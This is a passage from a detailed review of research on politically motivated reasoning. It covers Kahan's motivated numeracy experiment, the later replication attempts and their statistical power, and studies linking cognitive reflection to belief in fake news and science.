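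Another weakness of the experiment is that no rating was right or wrong. Whether the CRT measures open-mindedness is disputed, and Kahan wrote in the same post that he thinks it does not. A liberal who is convinced that liberals are more open-minded also has some reason to doubt a test that ranks them lower. Kahan needed a problem with a correct answer to show that people misjudged the evidence.

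### The skin cream and the handgun ban

Kahan and colleagues gave such a problem to 1,111 American adults in the spring of 2013 and published the results in 2017. Participants first took a nine-item numeracy test that included all three CRT puzzles, and scored 3.7 on average. Each participant then saw one table of numbers and answered one question about it.

Some participants read that medical researchers had tested a new cream for skin rashes. The researchers had counted how many patients got better or worse in two groups, one that used the cream for two weeks and one that didn't. Participants also read that rashes sometimes clear up or get worse on their own. They then had to decide whether patients who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than those who didn't. The table below shows one version of the results, with percentages calculated by the McGill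 Office for Science and Society in *When Numbers Get Politicized*.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 | 84% |

Most people compare the largest number, 223, with one of its neighbors. Among patients who used the cream, three times as many got better as got worse (223 against 75), so the cream seems to work. But this comparison ignores the patients who didn't use it, and five times as many of them got better as got worse.

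People who used the cream were more likely to get worse than those who didn't. If they had recovered at the same rate as the other patients, about 249 of the 298 would have got better, but only 223 did. The other tempting comparison, between those 223 and the 107 who got better without the cream, includes both groups but is misleading because more than twice as many people used the cream.

Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts gave the wrong answer. They then made a second version by swapping the headings "got better" and "got worse", which reversed both the correct answer and the one the shortcuts gave.

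For the other half of the participants, the researchers kept the same numbers but changed the subject. The table now described cities, some of which had recently banned people from carrying concealed handguns in public, and showed how many had an increase or decrease in crime over the next year. *Conditional probability experiment*, a classroom exercise based on the study, reproduces all four versions, which work as follows.

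| Subject | Heading above 223 and 107 | Tempting answer | Correct answer | Correct answer is congenial to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cream | Rash got better | Cream helps | Cream makes rashes worse | Neither side |
| Skin cream | Rash got worse | Cream makes rashes worse | Cream helps | Neither side |
| Handgun ban | Crime decreased | Ban goes with less crime | Ban goes with more crime | Conservative Republicans |
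| Handgun ban | Crime increased | Ban goes with more crime | Ban goes with less crime | Liberal Democrats |

In the handgun versions, then, if the correct answer suited a participant's politics, the tempting wrong answer did not, and vice versa. A liberal Democrat who saw 223 under "crime decreased" could glance at the table and wrongly conclude that the ban had worked.

Across all four versions, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing at random and shows how strongly people were drawn to the shortcuts. When the table was about skin cream, more numerate participants did better, and politics made no meaningful difference. But only 48% of people in the top half of numeracy scores got it right. The success rate was 75% among roughly the top tenth, who had answered at least seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly. When the same table was about handguns,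 that group's success rate was 57%.

Kahan and colleagues used a regression model to compare people who got seven answers right on the numeracy test ("high numeracy") with people who got three right ("low numeracy"). At each level, they estimated how much more often partisans who found the right answer congenial gave it than opponents who saw the same table. The gap was 25 percentage points (±10) at low numeracy and 45 points (±14) at high numeracy, an increase of 20 points (±16).

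The increase occurred because numeracy helped people much more when the correct answer suited their politics. The table shows how many percentage points higher the model's predicted probability of a correct answer was for high-numeracy partisans than for low-numeracy partisans on the same side.

| | Correct answer congenial | Correct answer uncongenial |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
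| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

On average, highly numerate participants were about 27 points more likely than less numerate ones to give the right answer when it was congenial, and 7 points more likely when it was uncongenial. The difference between these averages is the 20-point increase. This is close to what the motivated-reflection hypothesis predicts, which is that reflection helps only when the answer is congenial.

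The estimates indicate that numerate partisans were more accurate overall on the handgun problem than less numerate ones, although their remaining errors were more one-sided. They did at least as well when the data contradicted their political views and considerably better when the data supported them.

### Checking only unwelcome answers

Kahan and colleagues suggest that the numerate participants used their skill selectively. On this account, everyone first glances at the table and reaches the tempting answer. If that answer suits their side, they have no reason to keep thinking, and skilled people make the same mistake as unskilled ones. If the answer is unwelcome, they look again. Skilled people then compare the proportions and find that the data support their side, while unskilled people have more trouble finding the answer they want.

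The results for less numerate participants provide some support for this. If they had chosen whatever answer suited their politics without looking at the data, they would have done as well as numerate participants whenever that answer was correct, but they did much worse. So at least some seem to have tried to read the table, or to have accepted what it appeared to show, even when they disliked it.

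Under the proposed mechanism, numerate people reach the right answer when they make the effort, and they make mistakes when they stop too early on tables whose apparent result they like. This differs from the rationalizing that Kunda and others described, because nobody invents a bad argument. On this account, the supposed bias of reflective people in this experiment is partly a failure to reflect. If that is right, requiring everyone to calculate both percentages before answering should shrink the gap, whereas asking people to build the best case they can for their answer might not.

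However, Kahan and colleagues inferred the mechanism from the answers alone. They did not report how long participants spent on the table or ask them to show their working, so they could not tell whether numerate people stopped early on the congenial versions.

### The limits of the design

With a margin of ±16 around the 20-point increase, the data are consistent with a true increase of 4 to 36 points. The gap at low numeracy was already 25 points, so numeracy would hardly matter at the low end of that range but would more than double the gap at the high end. One experiment with this much uncertainty can't settle the question, and other researchers have since tried to repeat the result.

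The sample was large for a psychology experiment, but only about 280 people saw each version of the table. Only around a tenth of the sample scored seven or more on numeracy, which leaves fewer than 30 high scorers per version across the whole political spectrum. The "high numeracy" estimates therefore depend heavily on the regression model. Kahan and colleagues also chose the form of that model after plots of the data suggested that numeracy made little difference until scores were quite high. A curved relationship did fit better than a straight one, but choosing a model this way makes it easier to mistake a chance pattern for a real one.

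The estimated increase also differed between the two handgun versions. The gap between partisans grew by 29 points when the data favored the ban and by 10 when they went against it, though these estimates are too imprecise for the difference to mean much. The 2013 study also found a clear increase in only one of its two conditions, so neither experiment showed that skill widens the gap equally whichever side the evidence favors.

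A more basic limit is that the researchers could only measure numeracy, not randomly assign it. They did randomly assign the table each person saw, so they could be fairly confident that the subject and the headings affected the answers. But numerate people may also follow politics more closely, feel more strongly about guns, or know their party's position on guns better, and any of these could widen the gap even if numeracy itself had no effect. An experiment that taught a random half of the participants how to compare proportions would come closer to showing the effect of the skill itself.

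Kahan and colleagues also used each person's party and ideology, rather than a measure of their opinion of gun control, to infer which answer they would welcome. Some Democrats oppose handgun bans and some Republicans support them. If less numerate people disagree with their party on gun control more often, the gap between the parties would be smaller among them even if numerate people were no more biased.

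The two problems differed in more than their labels. In the skin cream problem, experimenters divided patients into groups, whereas in the handgun problem, the cities that banned concealed weapons had chosen to do so and might have differed from the others in ways that affected crime. A participant who knew some statistics might reasonably have distrusted the city data. Participants were asked only which cities were more likely to see crime rise or fall, so this doubt should not have changed their answers, but some may have answered the larger question of whether such bans work.

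A person of average politics and average numeracy was 26 points (±12) more likely to read the handgun table correctly when the data linked the ban to more crime than when the data linked it to less. To explain this unexpected result, Kahan and colleagues suggested that many participants on both sides had expected the ban to fail. If so, people's expectations affected how they read the numbers, whatever their party wanted to be true.

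That makes the main result harder to interpret, because partisans on the two sides presumably had different expectations as well as different wishes. People have more reason to recheck a surprising result than an expected one. Numerate people who did this would correct their mistakes mainly on tables that at first seemed to contradict their side, and would produce the same pattern of answers without wishing for any particular conclusion. Kahan and colleagues did not measure what participants believed about handgun bans beforehand, so they could not separate the effect of wishes from that of prior beliefs.

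## 2017 to 2026: attempts to repeat the finding on numerical skill

Since Kahan and colleagues ran their handgun experiment, other researchers have given similar tables to thousands of people in several countries. Nearly all these researchers found that politics affected how people read the numbers, but few found a larger effect among people with stronger numerical skills.

### A failed replication and the reply to it

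Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, were among the first researchers outside the original team to try to repeat the finding. Their participants were biased in general, but numerate participants did not show the extra bias that Kahan and colleagues had reported.

Ballarini and Sloman also had participants consider competing interpretations of the data before answering. Numerate participants were then more likely than less numerate ones to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs. Ballarini and Sloman concluded that numerate people are biased when they come up with an answer themselves, but not when they evaluate reasons for one. Mercier and Sperber's theory of reasoning makes a similar prediction.

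In a guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, Mark Brandt argued that Ballarini and Sloman's study could provide very little evidence about numeracy. Its 66 participants were all students, and about 1% of them, or roughly one person, were conservative. Each student solved several problems, whereas Kahan's participants each solved one. This allows a better comparison between problems, but it doesn't add conservatives or people who are bad at math. Brandt thought the result about competing interpretations was useful, but that Ballarini and Sloman should not have presented the rest as a replication.

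Kahan and Ellen Peters, one of his co-authors, published a reply in 2017. They argued that a fair test needs a large sample that represents ordinary Americans, and that failures to replicate may come from small convenience samples, made up of whoever is easy to recruit. They also reported repeating the experiment successfully with 1,596 people.

Their objection clearly applies to a sample of 66 students. The handgun experiment depended on comparing partisans at the top of the numeracy scale with partisans lower down, and a sample that lacks either group can't show a difference between them. But this kind of objection could be used to dismiss any failed replication, because every sample is unrepresentative in some way. To test it, researchers had to define an adequate sample and then collect one.

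### Other countries and other issues

Several teams tried the experiment on new issues. Nurse and Grant gave 504 Australians a version about climate change and found more bias among the more numerate people. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) later counted ten independent attempts: one success, which was Nurse and Grant's, six failures and three mixed results.

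One success in ten studies is weak support for the finding, because ten studies would produce at least one significant result in the predicted direction about a fifth of the time even if numeracy had no effect on bias. The six failures include Ballarini and Sloman's study, which is not strong evidence against the finding either.

*Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) reports a more informative failure to repeat the finding. The 746 participants, most of them British, saw either the skin cream table or one about a stricter entry policy for immigrants, which appeared to make radicalization either more common or less common. Connor and colleagues measured participants' politics with two scales of cultural values similar to those in Kahan's climate survey.

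They announced that they had reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect", which has caused some confusion. They meant that participants read the immigration table better when it suited their values. They tested separately whether this bias grew with numeracy and found no evidence that it did (P = 0.72 on one scale of values and 0.87 on the other). Their summary of earlier work has the same ambiguity. They counted four attempts and called all of them successful. One was by Kahan and Peters, and two others, by Washburn and Skitka and by Khanna and Sood, are not in Stagnaro and colleagues' count.

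There are several reasons not to give Connor and colleagues' null result much weight. They ran out of money before reaching their planned 1,600 participants. Participants spent ten minutes researching the topic online before seeing the table, which might have changed how they approached it. The numeracy test, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, was too easy to pick out the best reasoners. Numeracy also made little difference to accuracy. People who scored above average read the tables correctly 46% of the time, compared with 40% for those below average, which left little room for numeracy to help more when the correct answer suited people's views.

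Connor and colleagues also drew 10,000 samples from each of a series of simulated populations to check how large an effect they could have detected. Their sample was large enough to detect an effect that improved the model's fit by 0.0083. The political bias they found improved the fit by only 0.004 or 0.005 on the same measure. So they had a good chance of detecting an effect of numeracy only if it was larger than the bias itself.

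*Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2020 American experiment that varied the difficulty of the table. Its 1,202 online participants favored their own side's answer at every level of difficulty. More numerate people did better on every kind of problem but were neither more nor less biased.

But in that experiment a glance at the top row of the table gave the right answer, whereas in Kahan's it gave the wrong one. One of the difficult tables had 25 and 7 in the top row and 32 and 18 in the bottom row. Both the top row alone and the proportions, 78% against 64%, suggest that the treatment works. Kahan and his colleagues suspected that numerate people corrected the wrong answer only when they disliked it. When the first impression is right, a numerate person who checks it merely confirms it, so selective checking can't produce any bias.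 The experiment does show that people give partisan answers even when nothing about the table is misleading.

Lind and colleagues (2022) asked 1,015 people in Sweden about the effects of taking in refugees. According to Gustafsson and colleagues, 69% answered correctly when the answer suited their beliefs and 51% when it did not, but numerate people were not more biased. Two studies about COVID-19 also did not find a larger bias among the numerate. Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication, recording their plan of analysis before collecting the data. Stagnaro and colleagues classed the result as mixed.

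They also classed Guay and Johnston (2022) as mixed. Guay and Johnston mainly tested whether conservatives are more prone to politically motivated reasoning than liberals, and found little evidence that they are, as Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues note in their re-examination of the study. Briggs and colleagues had worried that liberals and conservatives might differ in numeracy, which would make such a comparison misleading. The same worry applies to Connor and colleagues' sample, in which people with more egalitarian or collectivist values were also more numerate.

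### The test that answered the reply

Stagnaro and colleagues tried to address Kahan and Peters's objection. They recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the original experiment, from AmeriSpeak, a panel that selects Americans at random instead of relying on volunteers. They checked with one of the original authors that this panel was representative enough, which makes it hard to dismiss the result because of the sample.

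In January 2022, Stagnaro and colleagues asked each participant for their position on one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. Participants then took a nine-question numeracy test and read about a study that compared cities with and without a policy on that issue. The table of results used the same four numbers as Kahan's, so the tempting answer was again wrong. The researchers randomly varied which conclusion about the policy was correct.

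On average across five issues, people in a random sample of Americans were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer fit their political views (95% interval 5.2 to 13.5). This is some of the best evidence that politics affects how people read data.

Numeracy helped participants to the same extent whichever side the answer favored. The numeracy coefficient was 0.111 for congenial answers and 0.110 for uncongenial ones. The interaction, which measures how much the congeniality effect changes with numeracy, was 0.002 (P = 0.94). The motivated-reflection hypothesis predicts a clearly positive interaction, whereas it would be negative if skill made people fairer.

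On gun control, the issue in the original experiment, the interaction was negative but not significant (−0.11, P = 0.089). The congeniality effect was 19 points among people in the lower half of numeracy scores and 2 points, indistinguishable from zero, among those in the upper half. Taxation was the only issue that leaned toward Kahan's pattern, and that result was not significant either (P = 0.069). With five issues tested, chance could easily produce one result leaning each way, so these results do not show that numeracy reduces bias about guns or increases it about taxes.

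Stagnaro and colleagues also tested whether prior beliefs could explain the bias. People were 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer matched what they already believed about the policy. Accounting for prior beliefs reduced the effect of political identity only slightly, from 9.3 to 8.1 points. Numerate people relied on their prior beliefs as much as others did.

These results closely match the equal-help pattern. Stagnaro and colleagues stress that they found some form of motivated processing, even though they rejected the claim about numeracy. Summaries that treat the study as a refutation of motivated reasoning in general omit that finding.

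### How large an effect could these studies have missed?

The table lists the attempts with at least 500 participants for which the sample, issue and result are clear.

| Study | Participants | Country | Issue | More bias among numerate people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and Peters, 2017 | 1,596 | United States | Gun control | Yes |
| Nurse and Grant, 2020 | 504 | Australia | Climate change | Yes |
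| Experiment with easier tables, 2020 | 1,202 | United States | Several | No |
| Connor and colleagues, 2020 | 746 | Mostly Britain | Immigration | No |
| Lind and colleagues, 2022 | 1,015 | Sweden | Refugees | No |
| Stagnaro and colleagues, 2023 | 2,355 | United States | Five issues | No |
| Gustafsson and colleagues, 2025 | 974 and 1,004 | Britain | Muslim prayer rooms | No |

A "no" in the last column may mean that numeracy makes no difference or that the study was too small to detect one. Finding out whether a bias differs between two groups takes far more people than finding the bias. Suppose that n people read a political table, that the answer is congenial for half of them, and that about half of all answers are correct. The 95% margins of error are then roughly:

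- for the congeniality effect: ±1.96/√n
- for the difference in that effect between the more numerate half and the less numerate half: ±3.92/√n

The margin of error for the difference is twice as large, so measuring the difference equally well takes four times as many people. Stagnaro and colleagues' sample gives margins of about 4 and 8 points. Connor and colleagues showed the immigration table to about 370 people, which gives a margin of about 20 points for the difference. Kahan and colleagues had reported an increase of about that size, so this study could hardly have distinguished their result from no effect. The original experiment, which showed its handgun tables to about 560 people, had the same problem. These margins are optimistic because they treat everyone as a committed partisan.

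Stagnaro and colleagues describe their null result as precise. The printed interval around their interaction runs from −0.04 to 0.0043. The upper figure is almost certainly a misprint for 0.043, since the interval should be roughly symmetric around the estimate of 0.002. The interval's width suggests that they measured numeracy in standard deviations. If so, the congeniality effect could rise by at most about 4 points for each standard deviation of numeracy.

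The high and low numeracy levels that Kahan and colleagues compared were a little under two standard deviations apart, judging by the spread of scores in their experiment. Over the same distance, Stagnaro and colleagues' data are compatible with an increase of up to about 8 points. This rules out the original estimate of 20, but the lower end of the original interval was 4, so a true increase of 4 to 8 points would be compatible with both experiments.

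A defender of the original finding could also argue in terms of proportions. The congeniality effect in the original experiment nearly doubled, from 25 to 45 points, but those figures compared liberal Democrats with conservative Republicans. Stagnaro and colleagues' average of 9 points includes people with weaker commitments. An effect that nearly doubled around that average would rise from about 7 points to 12, and a sample of 2,355 people is too small to rule out a 5-point increase. However, Stagnaro and colleagues also examined liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans separately and found interactions close to zero in both groups (0.006 and −0.001), though with less precision.

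The results on gun control are harder to explain away. The less numerate half showed a bias of 19 points, close to what Kahan and colleagues had found among their less numerate partisans. If numeracy magnified bias in proportion, the more numerate half should have shown a bias of at least 30 points, but it showed a bias of 2. The estimate is rough because only about a fifth of the sample saw this issue, but the P value implies an interval for the interaction of about −0.24 to 0.02, which excludes the value of about 0.11 that would correspond to the original result.

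Numerical skill could therefore still slightly increase or slightly reduce ideological bias. The large increase found in the handgun experiment is unlikely to hold generally when Americans read political data.

### Making the right answer easier to see

Kahan and colleagues suggested that people give partisan answers partly because they stop thinking too early. If so, the bias should shrink when the right answer takes less work to find. Gustafsson and colleagues tested this with two groups of about a thousand non-Muslim British adults.

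Half of each group saw the skin cream table, and the other half saw a table about whether German towns with more generous rules on Muslim prayer rooms had more or less support for Islamic extremism. Gustafsson and colleagues measured participants' ideology with a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers support for strict authority, conservatism and traditional values. They compared high and low scorers and left out those in the middle.

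All participants answered the question twice, with help the second time. In the first experiment, the help was a text that worked through the division and stated the resulting percentages. Accuracy rose from 53% to 63%, but the bias shrank only slightly. Gustafsson and colleagues suspect that many participants did not bother to read the text.

In the second experiment, they put the percentages in the table next to the counts. The figures below show how many people read the prayer room table correctly.

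| | Congenial | Uncongenial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High authoritarianism, counts only | 64% | 31% | 33 points |
| High authoritarianism, with percentages | 64% | 62% | 2 points |
| Low authoritarianism, counts only | 66% | 47% | 19 points |
| Low authoritarianism, with percentages | 87% | 74% | 13 points |

The average gap fell from 26 points to 8. Among people high in authoritarianism, accuracy improved only when the correct answer was one they disliked, and twice as many got that answer right once they saw the percentages. Most of them did not give the partisan answer, although they still could have.

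This suggests that much of the bias in these experiments depends on how much work it takes to find the right answer. That is consistent with Ballarini and Sloman's finding that numerate people accepted unwelcome interpretations when they had to consider them. It fits less well with the idea that people will find arguments to dismiss any evidence they dislike, although a question about what a table shows leaves little to argue about.

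No comparison group saw the same table twice without help, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Only 171 people with high or low authoritarianism scores saw the prayer room table in the second experiment, which makes each percentage in the table uncertain by about 15 points.

Gustafsson and colleagues also looked for a larger bias among numerate people in the first experiment and did not find one. The political half of that test included only 165 people. By the formula above, the margin of error would be about 30 points, so this result is almost no evidence of a failure to replicate. Their power calculation covered only the average bias, not its relationship with numeracy.

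They did find that political content reduced accuracy more among numerate people. In the first experiment, high scorers on a test that combined numeracy and cognitive reflection got 89% right on skin cream and 68% on prayer rooms. Low scorers got 41% and 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. The same thing happened in the second experiment, where high scorers dropped from 85% to 75%. Kahan and colleagues' best scorers had also done worse on handguns than on skin cream, so this part of their result seems to replicate.

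When numerate people lose accuracy on political topics, they might be making more mistakes in both directions because they put less effort into a political table or expect it to contain a trick. Or they might be making more mistakes in their own side's favor, as Kahan and colleagues reported. Gustafsson and colleagues had too few participants to tell which was happening.

### Tests that do not use the table

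People rarely form political opinions by reading a table of four numbers. Three studies from 2026 measured ability and bias in other ways, and none found that more capable people were clearly more biased.

In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) collected 4,963 ratings of news messages on political and other topics from 504 people in the United Kingdom. The researchers also measured participants' cognitive reflection and inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response. Participants favored messages that suited their ideology, but this bias probably had only a small relationship with either ability. On political topics, greater reflection was more likely to be associated with less bias than with more. The results for inhibitory control were inconclusive.

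This is weaker than a finding that reflection reduces bias, because it only shows which direction is more probable. But the study's use of cognitive reflection matters because the replications of the handgun experiment mostly measured numeracy, and the two are not interchangeable. Ben Tappin co-wrote both this study and the 2023 replication, so they are not fully independent.

In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, a German team (Stolp, Finn and colleagues, 2026) looked at education and political knowledge instead. The team wrote 20 factual claims about climate and energy or about migration and security, and participants judged each one true or false. The correct answer suited the left for ten claims and the right for the other ten. For example, one false claim was that Germany's greenhouse gas emissions are still rising every year, and people who are less worried about the climate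 may find it easier to accept that this is false.

Stolp and colleagues calculated the usual accuracy score of signal detection theory, d′, and added a bias score:

b′ = z(share correct when the answer suits the right) − z(share correct when the answer suits the left)

Someone who gets eight of ten right on one side and five of ten on the other has a score of 0.84 toward the first side. Someone who does equally well on both has a score of zero, however many mistakes they make. The size of the score, ignoring its sign, measures how one-sided a person is.

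Among 1,359 Germans, the size of the bias was unrelated to education (a correlation of 0.01). It increased slightly with political knowledge (0.15), which accounted for about 2% of the variation in bias. More accurate people were very slightly less biased (−0.09).

Stolp and colleagues see this as evidence for motivated reasoning and against the view that bias comes from a lack of knowledge or reasoning skill. But by their own account, theories of motivated reasoning predict that more capable people are more biased, and the correlation with education does not show this. The results fit better with Stanovich and West's view that bias is largely unrelated to ability. The small link with knowledge is consistent with Taber and Lodge's finding that people who know more about politics are more one-sided.

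They also found that people with a large bias on climate were hardly more likely than others to have a large bias on migration (a correlation of 0.10), although the direction of the bias was more consistent between the two topics (0.35). Stanovich and Toplak had made the same point about myside bias.

The scale has some weaknesses as a test of reasoning. Participants saw no evidence, so they answered from what they knew or guessed. A person who reads only newspapers that share her politics may know more facts that suit her side without reasoning badly about any of them. With ten claims on each side, luck also affects the scores a good deal, and the accuracy score was especially unreliable (0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.65 for the bias score in the smaller German sample). Such errors tend to weaken correlations, so the real relationships may be stronger than those Stolp and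 colleagues report. They did not test numeracy or reflection, and education is a crude substitute for either.

Ability may relate differently to how people feel about their opponents. *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity* reports its main finding in its title. In the last of its three studies, cognitive reflection again did not predict how much hostility people expressed. Hostility toward the other side is different from misreading evidence, but the different results for ability and reflection are a reason not to treat "good reasoners" as a single group.

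All of these studies except the one on hostility asked people to judge information. Kunda's theory suggests that skill should be most useful to a biased person when she has to make a case, because she can choose what to mention and leave out. *Do individuals selectively apply their scientific reasoning ability* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments that tested this. Participants, who differed in how well they could evaluate scientific evidence, had to communicate about flawed evidence that either supported or contradicted their beliefs.

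If capable people use their skill selectively, they should point out flaws in unwelcome evidence and keep quiet about the same flaws in welcome evidence, and do so more than people who have trouble spotting the flaws. In both experiments, the more capable participants let their beliefs affect what they wrote, but no more than the less capable participants did. The more capable participants' writing was also generally more accurate and transparent.

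## 2018 to 2026: evidence that false beliefs come from too little thinking

In the experiments on numerical skill, people had to interpret unfamiliar data. People more often meet political claims as news headlines, which require no calculation, only a simpler decision about whether to believe the claim. *Lazy, not biased* (Pennycook and Rand, 2019) used headlines to test the lazy-thinking account. If this account is right, people who reflect more should believe fewer false headlines, including those that suit their own side.

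### Judging true and false headlines

Pennycook and Rand ran two studies in 2017 with a total of 3,446 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants saw headlines laid out as Facebook posts. Half were true stories from mainstream outlets and half were fabrications, such as a report that a Pennsylvania court had granted the authority to remove Donald Trump after Russian meddling. Most headlines favored either Democrats or Republicans. Participants rated each headline's accuracy on a four-point scale and later took a seven-item Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT).

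The main outcome was discernment, which is a person's average rating of true headlines minus her average rating of false ones. Someone who gives true headlines 3.0 and false headlines 1.8 has a discernment of 1.2. Someone who believes everything or nothing has a discernment of zero. Pennycook and Rand standardized the ratings before subtracting, which makes their score similar to d′, the measure of sensitivity to truth in signal detection theory.

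They took the motivated-reflection hypothesis to predict that people with high CRT scores would be more likely to believe congenial false headlines, but they found the opposite. The table shows how CRT scores correlated with ratings and discernment in the larger study. A negative number under "false headlines" or "true headlines" means that high scorers believed those headlines less.

| | False headlines | True headlines | Discernment |
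|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton supporters, congenial headlines | −0.20 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Clinton supporters, uncongenial headlines | −0.21 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Trump supporters, congenial headlines | −0.14 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Trump supporters, uncongenial headlines | −0.17 | −0.01 | 0.15 |

High scorers had better discernment in every row, mostly because they rejected more false headlines. The overall correlation was 0.27 in the first study and 0.22 in the second, so CRT scores accounted for 5–7% of the variation in discernment. In the first study the correlation was still 0.24 when Pennycook and Rand left out headlines that participants had seen before, so high scorers weren't just remembering the news better.

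Pennycook and Rand had a separate group rate how likely each of the 44 political headlines was to be true. People with high CRT scores were less likely than others to believe implausible headlines and more likely to believe plausible ones. The more plausible the headline, the more positive the correlation between CRT scores and belief in it (r = 0.80 among Clinton supporters and 0.82 among Trump supporters). Reflective participants seem to have asked whether a story made sense. That works well on stories invented to spread online, which are often far-fetched, but it would work badly on a believable lie or a surprising truth.

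Pennycook and Rand concluded that people fall for fake news because they fail to think, not because their thinking is motivated. The first claim fits their data better than the second, because discernment, the rating of true headlines minus the rating of false ones, is a poor measure of partisan bias. Suppose a reader rates true headlines 3.2 and false ones 2.0 when they suit her side, and 2.8 and 1.6 when they don't. She rates headlines that suit her side 0.4 higher whether or not they are true, but her discernment is 1.2 in both cases because the subtraction cancels out this bias.

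Participants rated false headlines as more accurate when the headlines fit their politics. Pennycook and Rand suggest that this was because the two sides had different prior beliefs about what was plausible.

Their appendix also contains weak evidence that the bias grew with reflection, as the motivated-reflection hypothesis predicts. Among Trump supporters, higher CRT scores went with less belief in the most pro-Democratic headlines (a coefficient of −0.21) but not in the most pro-Republican ones (0.06), a statistically significant difference. Clinton supporters showed a smaller difference in favor of their own side (−0.04 for the most pro-Democratic headlines and −0.18 for the most pro-Republican). These differences were at most a quarter as large as the difference for plausibility, and a simpler comparison across the 44 headlines found nothing significant.

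### Slanted headlines and disputed science

Fabricated stories may be so easy to reject that even a partisan skilled at reasoning would struggle to talk herself into believing them. Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond "fake news"*, therefore added slanted headlines about real events. One said that Trump had said "stupid things" on Fox, without specifying what they were. The researchers showed true, false and slanted headlines to 1,973 Americans. About half were asked whether each headline described a real event accurately and without bias, and the rest were asked whether they would share it.

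People with higher CRT scores were no more likely to accept false or slanted headlines that suited their side. They were better at telling true headlines from false or slanted ones in most comparisons, and worse in none. But the question combined accuracy with fairness, so a participant could answer "no" just because she noticed a headline's insulting tone. The results show that reflective people recognize slanted writing, which is easier than working out what a slanted story leaves out.

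In *Science Beliefs, Political Ideology, and Cognitive Sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres (2022) asked two samples of Americans (691 and 1,018 people) how much they agreed with 17 statements on topics such as climate change, vaccines and acupuncture. The researchers measured reasoning ability by combining the CRT, a scale of actively open-minded thinking and a test of whether people find meaningless but impressive-sounding sentences profound.

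With two parties and two samples, this produced 68 correlations between reasoning ability and the pro-science answer. Forty were positive, 22 were indistinguishable from zero and six were negative. Three of the negative correlations were for a statement that some transgender people return to their original gender. The statement is true, but a careful reader might have rejected it because it seems to imply that many do.

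Pennycook and colleagues reasoned that if people use their ability to defend their party's position, the correlations should run in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans. This happened on only three issues (climate change, evolution and the Big Bang), and only in the second sample. They concluded that the evidence for Kahan's identity-protective cognition was weak.

Their test is too strict. Even Kahan's handgun experiment would have failed it, because numerate partisans there were no less accurate than others when the correct answer conflicted with their politics. A fairer test is whether ability helps more when the pro-science answer fits a person's politics. The table shows the correlations for the three issues most closely linked to party in the first sample, followed by two on which the parties differed little.

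| Issue | Democrats, first and second sample | Republicans, first and second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 0.30, 0.40 | −0.04, −0.16 |
| Sexism and the gender pay gap | 0.00, 0.02 | 0.22, 0.32 |
| Gender ambiguity | 0.37, 0.29 | −0.02, 0.04 |
| Vaccines | 0.37, 0.46 | 0.31, 0.48 |
| Genetically modified foods | 0.35, 0.31 | 0.23, 0.33 |

On vaccines and genetically modified foods, more able people in both parties were more likely to give the pro-science answer. On the three partisan issues, this was true only in the party that liked the answer. On the pay gap, the researchers counted the answer that conservatives preferred as pro-science. This pattern seems to fit the motivated-reflection hypothesis better than one would expect from the total of 40 positive correlations.

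Still, these are correlations between survey answers, and more able people may know their party's position better. Some of the differences between parties are probably due to chance. On acupuncture, for example, greater ability was correlated with skepticism only among Democrats in the first sample and only among Republicans in the second, although the parties did not disagree about acupuncture.

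The effect of reflection may also depend on whether people want to be right. Yilmaz and Ståhl (2025), in *Pro‐Science Beliefs*, used the same 17 statements in two studies of about 500 people and asked participants how much they valued basing their beliefs on logic and evidence. In the first study, conservatives with higher CRT scores were less accepting of mainstream science if they cared little about logic and evidence, and more accepting if they cared a lot. This fits Kunda's distinction between accuracy goals and directional goals. The second study did not reproduce the more basic finding that reflection goes with accepting mainstream science mainly among people who value rationality, but that finding held when Yilmaz and Ståhl pooled the two studies.

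### Experiments that change how much people think

People with high CRT scores differ from others in what they read and know, so these correlations cannot show that thinking itself improves judgment. Several teams have instead varied how long people could think.

In *Fake news, fast and slow* (2020), Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook had people judge headlines within seven seconds while doing a second task that took up some of their attention. The participants could then revise their answers without a time limit or second task. Sultan, Tump and colleagues summarize the results in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (2022). The revised answers were more accurate, mainly because people believed fewer of the false headlines. Answers from a separate group that had unlimited time from the start were also more accurate than the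 hurried first answers, so the improvement did not depend on answering twice. Accuracy improved for both congenial and uncongenial headlines.

Sultan and colleagues ran their own experiment with 760 American Democrats and Republicans, using a six-second limit on each answer and no second task. They measured how well participants told true headlines from false ones separately from how readily they called headlines true. The time limit reduced accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6%. Participants were more ready to believe headlines that suited their politics, and the limit did not change this bias. The bias was 0.21 among people with unlimited time, and the estimated change under the limit was 0.00 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.08). The limit was mild, however, since the median answer in a pilot study without one took 6.9 seconds.

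In *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (2021), Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues used tables of four numbers like those in the handgun experiment. About 1,200 Swedes read one table about refugees and crime and another about gender quotas and company performance. Half of them had a limit of 45 seconds for each table and took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 56 for people without a limit.

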